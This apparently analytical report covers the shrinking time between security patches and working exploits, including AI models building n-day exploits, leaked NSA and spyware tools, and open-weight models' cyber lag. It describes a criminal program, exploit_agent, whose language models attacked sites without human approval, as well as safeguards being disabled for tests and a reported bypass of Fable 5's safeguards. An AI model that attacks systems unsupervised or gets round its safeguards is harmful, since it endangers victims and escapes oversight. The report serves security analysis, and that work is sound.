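The test left out several difficulties that a real attacker could face. The researchers had already separated the security fixes from the many other changes. The target was SpiderMonkey alone, so an attacker would still have to get past Firefox's other defences. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards that limit what its public models will do. Each reported time is the fastest of three attempts, and a single attempt would take longer on average. The difference matters little when the wait for a release is 19 days, but it matters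 for claims measured in hours.

Xiao and colleagues then tested the models on the Windows kernel to see whether the results depended on having source code. They chose 21 flaws Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. The models worked from the compiled files, automatically reconstructed code and Microsoft's short public notices. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash the system, the first in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200.

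It then produced eight full exploits that gave an ordinary user's account complete control of the machine. They cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 came close but finished none. Ablon and Bogart had estimated the labour for one of BUSBY's exploits at about $30,000, but those were zero-days, which somebody had to find first. The flaws in the Windows test are also useful only to someone who already has access to the computer, so an attacker would have to get in some other way before using them.

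Mandiant's 2020 analysis of n-days found that 16 of 25 flaws had taken attackers a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, and a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in widely used network equipment, took about two weeks. Mandiant's month and Mythos Preview's hour measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the danger has grown several hundredfold. Mandiant's dates come from real attacks, so they include the time before an attacker took an interest in the flaw, found targets and worked out how to reach them. Xiao and colleagues say that these steps still take time. The comparison does show that writing the exploit no longer has to be the slow part.

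Mythos Preview also failed to build an exploit for ten of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows ones. Given a patch, a strong model nearly always found the mistake, but it built an exploit within three attempts less than half the time. More attempts would presumably raise that share.

The Windows results cast doubt on Microsoft's exploitability ratings, which administrators use to decide which patches to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 13 of those 14, and gained full control through one rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues think the ratings reflect what human researchers find worth their time. An attacker who can try every patch of the month for a few thousand dollars doesn't have to choose among them, but may not want to exploit them all. One good way into a company is usually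 enough, which may partly explain why such a small share of flaws is exploited.

### An open-weight model and unshipped Firefox fixes

Anthropic could limit who used Mythos Preview. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) asked whether such limits still protect anyone. They used GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks it first among open-weight models.

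Their test was closer to a real attack than Anthropic's. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it away as soon as the page loaded, with no click or download. Such a page could steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in. The target was the whole current release of Firefox. GLM-5.3 received a few simple tools, that release and everything that was public on the day it came out. It got one opening instruction, to look for fixes that the stable version did not yet contain, and no help after that. It had to recognise the disguised security fixes among all the other changes, decide which to use and work out how to combine them.

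The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took about 12. Attacking each version cost about $1,000 at providers' prices for the model. Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, but this evidently didn't stop the model from spotting them.

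The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox experiments, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment for the model, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal could avoid some of that expense, for instance by testing on an ordinary computer, but would also need to find out by trial which tools and instructions work. The $1,000 figure is a fair estimate of the cost of a seventh exploit, but it is too low for the first because the researchers did a good deal of work before their first successful attempt. Now that the study has shown the approach works, a newcomer can expect to waste less along the way.

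In the attacks on the most recent versions, the flaws revealed by the public fixes gave GLM-5.3 some control inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections stopped it from reading files. To get past them, the model used a second flaw that nobody had published. According to Cornelißen, it found that flaw again, without help, in every attempt. So these attacks combined an n-day with a zero-day, and the zero-day was easy to rediscover, at least for anyone using GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. They expect similar attacks to be harder from now on, but nobody has shown yet whether the model could find a replacement.

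The same approach failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about another $100,000 on it. They warn against taking this as proof that Chrome is safe, since a better prompt or a stronger model might succeed, and Z.ai's competitors were about to release stronger models. The failure does show that a public fix doesn't automatically lead to an exploit, because the outcome also depends on the product's other defenses.

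No provider's safeguards interfered, including Z.ai's own. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. Stricter safeguards would have forced a determined user to run the weights on rented computers, which is more trouble but not much of an obstacle.

Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could chain the flaws together. But fewer people test a fix that is kept private. The fix for the first Dirty Frag flaw accidentally introduced another, even though the fix was public. Firefox and Chrome have also moved to weekly updates. If a fix enters the public code at a random moment in the week and ships with the next release, it waits three and a half days on average. An attacker who needs 48 hours to build an exploit would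 finish before the release for about 71% of such fixes, and one who needs 12 hours for about 93%. Weekly releases shorten the period in which an exploit is useful, but they are too slow to prevent most exploits.

Browsers are among the best-protected products in this respect because they update themselves and users only have to restart them. Epoch AI's researchers worry more about router software and phone operating systems, where, Cornelißen reports, updates often take weeks or months.

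### Attackers using patches

Until late 2026, there was little evidence that criminals were doing this with AI. In March, Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 to be the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still stemmed from human and organisational failures. On 17 November 2026, Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers using AI to find flaws and break in through them without a person directing the steps.

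Its analysts had found a server that somebody had left open to the internet. The server held a program called exploit_agent, which ran around the clock. The program compared versions of popular website software from before and after security fixes, wrote an attack for each flaw it identified and, without waiting for a person's approval, launched it against sites that still ran the old version. Several language models did the work, some of them on the operator's own computers, out of any AI company's reach.

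The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for moving further into a network after a break-in. The operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* adds that the program's comments were in Russian, which suggests a Russian-speaking developer or operator, though Google hasn't said who it was.

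Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that the system had gained unauthorised access to organisations. The accounts are good evidence that somebody has automated every step from patch to attack, but they don't include how many sites the system broke into or how often its attacks failed, so they don't show how well the automation works. Google also described an August campaign against customers of PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers. As in the first campaign, the attackers didn't need a secret flaw. They used language models to test known flaws and draw up lists of targets, and hit hundreds of organisations.

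### PHP2Shell

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose language is known. In August 2026, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, found two critical flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without a password. The table follows the disclosure and draws mainly on *PHP2Shell* by Fastly, a company that carries and filters web traffic. The two entries from Amazon come from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

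| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread on forums, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP Foundation announces the coming patch and brings it forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working, then deletes it |
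| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several further exploits |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes packages that already contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the official patches |

The attempt on 17 October came four days before the official patch and three days before the leaks began. Amazon says it doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Someone may have passed on information under embargo, or an outsider may have found the flaws independently. PHP's maintainers had also known of the underlying problem for two years but did not at first see it as a cause for concern, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). More people could therefore have come across it than the embargo's list of recipients suggests.

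In a time-to-exploit series, that one attempt would put PHP2Shell at −4 days, whether or not it could have worked. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it was unclear whether the attempts seen before the patch would have succeeded against real systems. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes a researcher at Pluto Security who thought that most of the public exploits didn't work reliably, because a standard defence randomises where code sits in memory. If an analyst counted only successful attacks, PHP2Shell's figure would move to some day after the patch. A mean that combines first attempts with first successes would be a poor measure of how long either takes.

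The early traffic fits the idea that a rumour is enough to set people searching. Tools named after PHP2Shell appeared in Fastly's records at 03:59 on 21 October, eight hours after the video and ten hours before the official release. By 14:00 more than 100 internet addresses had used such tools. But about a third of the traffic that Fastly stored up to midday the next day was labelled defensive by its senders, and a tool named after a flaw may not be able to exploit it. The announcement brought in far more attackers than the leaks had. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours and eventually millions.

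Real attacks followed within days. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that a researcher at the AI search firm Perplexity recorded attackers running their own code on decoy servers he had set up under conditions that favoured the attackers. On 26 October CISA added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

### Machines that stay open

PHP2Shell was no longer secret by 21 October, but it kept most of its value to attackers. Nearly a week later, the scanning company Censys counted 32.5 million PHP services that still reported a vulnerable version and 11.2 million, about one in four, that had updated, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Owners had upgraded roughly 4.3 million services on each of 22 and 23 October, and then the rate fell sharply.

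Censys' count has known errors. Some Linux distributions add a fix without changing the version number, so patched servers can look vulnerable, and more than 60 million services don't report a version. A larger problem is that many owners have no official patch to install. PHP issued no fix for versions 8.1 and older, and Tom's Hardware puts the share of installations on unsupported versions at 73%. Unless their owners upgrade or someone else supplies a fix, those servers will be open to anyone with a reliable exploit for as long as they run.

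Companies are also slow to patch supported software. According to The Costa Rica News, Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took a median of 43 days to finish installing a patch, up from 32. The same article left the minus sign off Mandiant's figure, so its numbers deserve a little caution, but a wait of several weeks matches the experience of most large organisations.

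How much this harms defenders depends on when an exploit appears. Suppose, for illustration, that the remaining organisations install a patch at a constant rate, so half have installed it by the median time, half of the rest after the same time again, and so on. The table gives the average number of days an organisation is open to a working exploit.

| | Median installation time 32 days | Median installation time 43 days |
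|---|---|---|
| Exploit ready 30 days after the patch | 24 days | 38 days |
| Exploit ready 1 day after the patch | 45 days | 61 days |

Slower installation and faster exploits together raise the exposure from 24 days to 61. Slower installation would have added 14 days if exploits had stayed as slow as most of those in Mandiant's 2020 analysis, and faster exploits would have added 21 if installation had stayed at 32 days.

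Fast exploits make the greatest difference to organisations that update quickly. Xiao and colleagues used Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service as an example of prompt updating, since it typically offers a patch to 90% of a company's machines within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Such a company was almost completely safe from an attacker who needed a month. Mythos Preview finished its eight Windows exploits before any of those machines would have received the update. A company that takes 43 days to update was already exposed to the slower attacker, and faster exploits extend that exposure by a few weeks.

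## Leaks, theft and resale

WannaCry used an exploit that the NSA had written years earlier and the Shadow Brokers had published online, so its makers did not have to build one from Microsoft's patch. A leak like this can give others a secret tool without anyone rediscovering the flaw it exploits. A tool can also spread when a target captures it, when an employee sells it, or when several customers of one supplier receive the same code.

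### EternalBlue

The exploit, EternalBlue, attacked Windows. Most of what the public knows about its history comes from former NSA employees who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, whose article the Daily Herald ran as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. The former employees said the agency used the exploit for more than five years and that the intelligence it brought in was "unreal". At first it often crashed the target's computer, which could have exposed the operation, so a senior supervisor had to approve each target. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw. One former employee said that targets who noticed the exploit and used it themselves could have endangered the whole Defense Department.

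In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers published a first set of NSA tools. Officials decided the tools had lost much of their intelligence value and that the NSA should warn the makers of the affected software. Microsoft released its patch on 14 March 2017, according to its *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. CERT-EU (2019), which handles security incidents for the EU's institutions, dates the Shadow Brokers' release of the larger set to 14 April. WannaCry struck on 12 May, encrypting files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanding a ransom to restore them. It disrupted hospitals in Britain, the Interior Ministry in Russia and tax offices in Brazil.

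The theft led the NSA to disclose the flaw, which gave users a month to install a patch before the exploit was published. Many had still not installed it two months after its release. An attacker with only the patch would have needed time and skill to write an exploit, but the Shadow Brokers had published finished code that a novice could use.

EternalBlue stayed private for more than five years, not far from the 6.9-year mean for BUSBY's exploits, but that mean excludes theft. Unlike rediscovery, theft can take an agency's whole stock at once. It is unclear how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, but former officials said the tools were identical to ones taken by Harold Martin, a contractor accused of removing nearly the agency's entire library of hacking tools. If someone stole an agency's whole library once every twenty years on average, the mean time before somebody else had a given exploit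 would fall only from 6.9 years to 5.1, but the agency would lose its whole stock each time.

### Copies in use before the leak

At least two Chinese groups had NSA tools or exploits before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes an espionage group that attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. Its tool installed a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor (software that lets an attacker back into a machine). The Shadow Brokers released DoublePulsar more than a year later.

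Buckeye's tool needed two Windows flaws, both zero-days at the time. The NSA had used one of them in two exploits of its own, and Microsoft patched it in March 2017. Buckeye apparently found the other, which revealed the target's memory layout. Symantec reported that flaw to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it in March 2019, almost three years after the first known attack. Buckeye had seemingly disappeared in mid-2017, but somebody continued to use the tool for at least another year.

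Symantec doesn't know how Buckeye got the NSA code. It thinks the group may have recorded the network traffic from an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from it. It considers theft from a badly secured server or help from an insider less likely. Buckeye had only a few of the tools and never used the NSA's program for managing them, as one would expect if it had seen a single operation. But its DoublePulsar was newer than the one the Shadow Brokers leaked, and the tool's original developers may have written the extra layer of code that disguised it. Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers* is firmer than Symantec's own report, presenting the case as the first in which Symantec had seen a group recover unknown tools used against it.

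The evidence of copying is stronger for APT31, another Chinese group. The American defence contractor Lockheed Martin caught and reported a Windows exploit, which Microsoft attributed to APT31. Itkin and Cohen (2021), in *The Story of Jian*, a study for the security company Check Point, noticed that the exploit gathered many details about the target's version of Windows but used only three, which is odd in a tool written for one job. They searched for other files containing the same table of settings and found two NSA tools from the Shadow Brokers' release.

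One of these tools, code-named EpMe, attacked the same flaw and dated from 2013 or earlier. Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had obtained the actual files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions, and had built its own copy during 2014. The copy's internal date, October 2014, could have been faked, but the wrapper around the exploit carries two matching dates from May 2015 and sat in a folder named for that year. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. The NSA's exploit therefore stayed out of public view for about four years, but the agency may have been its only holder for less than two. Lockheed Martin's role suggests that APT31 used it against an American target.

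### Exploits with several customers

Companies that sell spyware to governments supply the same exploits to more than one customer, so no customer can count on exclusive access. Google attributed to these companies 35 of the 72 zero-days known to have been used against its products since mid-2014 and called the figure a minimum, according to Security Affairs.

Spyware vendors' exploits also reach attackers who may never have been customers. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) describes attacks that Google found on visitors to two Mongolian government websites, which the attackers had altered to secretly load hostile code. In November 2023 the code attacked iPhones with an exploit triggered in exactly the same way as one that the vendor Intellexa had used that September. In July 2024 it attacked Chrome on Android phones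 through a flaw that another vendor, NSO Group, had exploited in May.

Google suspected with moderate confidence that APT29, a group backed by the Russian government, was behind the Mongolian attacks, but didn't know how it had obtained the exploits. The attackers may have obtained the iPhone and Chrome exploits in different ways. Their iPhone exploit also shared most of its supporting code with the vendor's, which suggests a common author or supplier. Their Chrome exploit worked on three versions of the browser, while NSO's covered versions 107 to 124, and Google concluded that the attackers had adapted it. The vendors' exploits had been zero-days, but patches existed for all these flaws by the time of the Mongolian attacks, which made them n-days.

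The iPhone hacking kit Coruna had at least three kinds of user in 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026). The kit contained 23 exploits, combined into five complete attacks on iPhones running software released from September 2019 to December 2023. Analysts first captured parts of it in February, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone and looked for cryptocurrency to steal.

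All the flaws that the Coruna kit exploited had patches by the time Google saw it in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). But the kit also included unpublished methods for bypassing the iPhone's other defences. Google warned that several groups now have these methods and can combine them with new flaws, so Coruna's users would keep some of what they had gained even if every iPhone were updated.

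Nobody has publicly established who wrote Coruna. In Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026), Rocky Cole, a cofounder of the mobile security firm iVerify, calls an American origin likely but not certain. Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Google says only that it is unclear how the kit spread, and that its spread suggests an active market in second-hand exploits.

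A newer iPhone kit, DarkSword, has spread in much the same way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes several groups using it since November 2025 to attack people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The groups included customers of a Turkish spyware company and the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna. The version used in Ukraine did not support iOS 18.7, although a version used in attacks that began earlier did. That would make sense if a supplier had given different customers different versions. A week after the kit was identified, a version of it leaked onto the internet and came into wider use, according to Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026).

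### An insider's sale

Trenchant sells its exploits only to the US government and selected allies. From 2022, Peter Williams, an Australian executive at the company, sold some of them to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that he admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years.

Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reconstructs the dates from court records. In April 2022 Williams used a false name to approach the broker, Operation Zero, and agreed to sell a first exploit for about $240,000. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams copied it to a portable drive. The company learned only in October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, that a foreign broker was offering a component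 of a Trenchant product. It had Williams oversee the investigation, which found that nobody had broken into the secure network. He signed his last contract in June 2025, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft.

The contracts help explain why the sales stayed hidden for so long. The broker promised an initial payment and further payments for as long as the code kept working. Public disclosure would have cost both the seller and the buyer money, so they had as much reason as Trenchant to keep the flaws secret. The flaws remained private even though Trenchant no longer had exclusive access to them.

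According to MeriTalk, the US Treasury said that the buyer, Operation Zero, had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. His contracts promised more than $4 million in total. Trenchant's loss was put at $35 million, but Zero Day could not trace that figure to a source.

The court records don't specify what Williams sold, though some press reports have speculated that he sold the Coruna kit. The dates would allow it, since the kit's newest exploits attack iPhone software that was current in December 2023, when he signed one of his contracts. But the earliest user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that it remains unclear how the kit leaked.

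### How long each tool was out

The intervals in the table measure different things, so it would be a mistake to average them.

| Tool | From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | Public release, 14 April 2017 | WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | 28 days |
| DoublePulsar, in Buckeye's version | Buckeye's first known use, 31 March 2016 | Shadow Brokers' release, 14 April 2017 | 12.5 months |
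| EpMe, as copied by APT31 | Date inside the copy, October 2014 | Microsoft's patch, March 2017 | About 2 years 5 months |
| iPhone exploit matching Intellexa's | Intellexa's use, September 2023 | Suspected APT29 use, November 2023 | About 2 months |
| Chrome exploit resembling NSO's | NSO's use, May 2024 | Suspected APT29 use, July 2024 | About 2 months |
| Coruna | Surveillance customer's use, February 2025 | Chinese criminals' use, end of 2025 | About 10 months |
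| Trenchant's components | First sale, April 2022 | Trenchant learns of a leak, October 2024 | 2.5 years |

In the Buckeye, APT31 and Trenchant cases, a rival had the tool for at least a year before its owner or the public found out. During that time, an owner who concluded that the tool was still exclusive because nothing had appeared in public would have been wrong.

Using a tool gives other people a chance to capture it. NSA managers evidently knew this when they required approval for each EternalBlue target, and Coruna's developers made the kit stop if an iPhone was in Lockdown Mode, a restrictive setting for people who expect sophisticated attacks. Even so, Google recovered more of Coruna as the kit's users became less selective. It recovered parts of one attack in February, three browser exploits in the summer, and the whole kit at the end of the year, after criminals using it left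 a test version on one of their sites with the developers' internal names still in it.

Public release can turn a spy agency's tool into a mass attack within weeks, as it did with EternalBlue, but it doesn't always. The Shadow Brokers' April release also contained EpMe and a related exploit, EpMo. Almost four years later, Itkin and Cohen could find no earlier public mention of EpMo. Both exploits are useful only to someone who already has access to a machine, whereas EternalBlue could spread from one computer to the next. A leaked exploit is dangerous when it spreads by itself and targets software many people have failed to patch, and few exploits meet both conditions.

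Large public leaks are hard to miss, so the list of them is likely to be nearly complete. Secret captures of exploits are much harder to detect, and the known cases probably underrepresent them. Itkin and Cohen could identify APT31's exploit as a copy only because the Shadow Brokers had published the original. Without that release, Chinese hackers would still appear to have found the flaw themselves, and a count of rediscoveries would include it.

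Suppose, for illustration, that defenders eventually notice one in three captured tools in use, and that the original becomes public for one in four of those. There would then be about twelve captured tools for each case that researchers can prove. Nobody knows the true fractions, but the known captures are a minimum. They are also weak evidence of how long such copies usually last, because a copy that has been in use for years has had more chances to be caught. Some copies used on only a handful of targets may never be recorded.

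### Four ways a closed model's ability can spread

An AI developer can also lose control of a private capability without anyone building an equal one. A thief can steal the model's weights. Customers can resell access to their accounts, and criminals can steal accounts. Users can bypass the safeguards that stop a public model from helping with attacks. A competitor can train its own model on the answers of the developer's model, which is called distillation.

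Stolen weights would be the closest equivalent to the Shadow Brokers' release, because the thief could do whatever the user of an open-weight model can. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive, so an insider like Williams is as plausible a threat as a hacker. The thief would need expensive computers to run the model, though, and might lack the harness the developer built around it. A spy agency that stole a model would keep quiet about it, and the Trenchant case shows that a developer should conclude little from seeing no sign of a theft.

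Access to someone else's account is worth less, because the developer can close it. The buyer keeps the capability for days or months and depends on the seller for further access, as Operation Zero depended on Williams for follow-on support. The buyer also faces the same safeguards as the real customer, unless the account belongs to an approved organisation with fewer restrictions. Widening access to a restricted model therefore adds accounts worth stealing. But these accounts are worth less to attackers who have alternatives. The operator of exploit_agent, the automated attack program Google found in November 2026, ran some of its models on its own computers, so it needed no one else's account for those.

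Distillation resembles what Symantec thinks Buckeye did, since the copier learns from what it can observe and never has the original. The copy may be good at whatever the answers covered and poor at everything else. If the public model refuses to write exploits, the copier will find few in its answers, but may still learn a good deal of general programming, which exploit writing needs. Evidence that a rival has harvested a model's answers therefore does not show that the rival has gained its hacking ability. Showing that would require comparing the rival's model before and after training on the answers.

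It is equally hard to tell from test results whether one model was distilled from another. An open-weight model that matches a closed one some months later may have learned from it, or its developers may have reached the same level through their own data and published research. Check Point proved copying from leftover fields in the code, but test scores don't provide similar evidence.

### The order of June 2026

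In June 2026, US officials learned of a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic had built on Mythos 5. The safeguards were meant to keep users from its strongest hacking abilities. The Commerce Department responded on 12 June by using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone, and did so that evening. Its weaker models stayed available.

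The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said officials had told it that they acted after learning of the technique. The company called the technique narrow because it unlocked the hacking ability in only one instance. It also said the technique would bring out similar abilities in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that the department had sent the letter.

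The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests the most likely basis was a power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used that power for computer chips going to China, but never so broadly. Some observers suspected a political motive, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Dean Ball, a former administration adviser quoted by Kahn, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security.

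In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of approved organisations, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

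This is decent evidence that someone found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, since Anthropic disputed how much the technique mattered, not that it existed. It is poor evidence that hacking ability spread, because neither side pointed to an attack that used the technique. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public that month, so it had a strong incentive to call the technique narrow, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders check. The reversal doesn't settle the disagreement either, because the commitments may have fixed a real problem or may have given officials a way to back down.

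Withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from a determined attacker if Anthropic was right that the technique also worked on GPT-5.5. Even if Anthropic was wrong, the order could only stop new requests, and anyone who learned the technique before 12 June could have kept any exploits Fable 5 had already written.

Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, pointed out that earlier attempts to control the export of software, such as encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. Encryption software could be copied, so one exported copy was enough to defeat the rule. Fable 5's weights, however, stayed on computers Anthropic controlled, so the company could switch the model off worldwide within hours. No government could have done that with Coruna or an open-weight model.

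## How far open-weight models trail closed models in hacking ability

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off, but that would keep its hacking ability from attackers only until they could download an equally good model. Several organisations have tried to measure how long open-weight models take to match closed models at hacking, and their figures mostly fall between four and eight months. Much of the spread comes from how they calculated the figures.

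### How to calculate a lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as an open-weight model on a test, then count the time between their release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scored 51. The first closed model to reach that score was GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so the lag was 3.4 months.

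The 3.4-month lag covers only scores that open models have already reached, much as the average for BUSBY's dead exploits left out the live ones. It therefore doesn't indicate when an open model will match Claude Fable 5, the best closed model on the index at the time, which scored 60. Leaving out unmatched scores matters little while closed models improve steadily, but it matters a lot after a sudden jump. An open model released soon after the jump may match a closed model from just before it, and the measured lag would then be as short as before.

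Small differences in score can also change the estimated lag by months. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025. If Kimi K2.6's true score was two points lower, which is within the index's margin of error, GPT-5 had already matched it and the lag was more than eight months.

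The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. Developers use their models internally before releasing them, and Tech Jack Solutions notes in a summary of Epoch AI's work that the comparison omits unreleased closed models, so the real lag may be longer. If a lab had a closed model for two months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months is really six. The open model's developer also had its model before publishing it, but that doesn't shorten the lag for outside attackers, who can't use the model until the weights are online.

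Few people can run the largest open models at home. For example, CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best closed models within a year. An attacker who can rent more powerful computers can use the larger open models sooner.

The harness can make more difference than the model. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can review code, find the flaw and confirm it is real, Z.ai reported 77.2% for GLM-5.2 and 84.5% for its successor, GLM-5.3. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS ran both models in its own harness and got 93.6% and 95.0%. That harness added 16 points to GLM-5.2's score, more than twice the 7 points Z.ai gained with the new model.

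Z.ai gave Mythos 5 a score of 83.8% on the same test, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only a week before GLM-5.2 came out. Mythos 5 might also have scored higher with NSFOCUS's help, so comparing Z.ai's figure with NSFOCUS's result for GLM-5.2 would give an unrealistically short lag of one week. Less extreme comparisons have the same problem whenever more work has gone into one side's tools. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems and tied with some closed models. Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness.

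### The UK institute's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested the models on short tasks that each measure one skill, and on simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end.

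The 70 short tasks included finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking ciphers and working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person who knew little about security, 25 needed one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

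GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Both of those models came out on 5 February, which puts GLM-5.2 a little over four months behind. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The main simulated network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier, in November 2025. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

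AISI summarised these results as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open models it had tested internally from January to September 2025. This range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the network test, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on that test must have been more than seven months.

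AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it comes from only a few networks. AISI also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The second problem might be easier to fix with a better harness. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

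The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs would help if V4-Pro sometimes gets much further than its average, but not if it always stops at the same obstacle.

The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came out before April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. So a four-month lag for a model released in June did not mean that an open model would match Mythos Preview in August.

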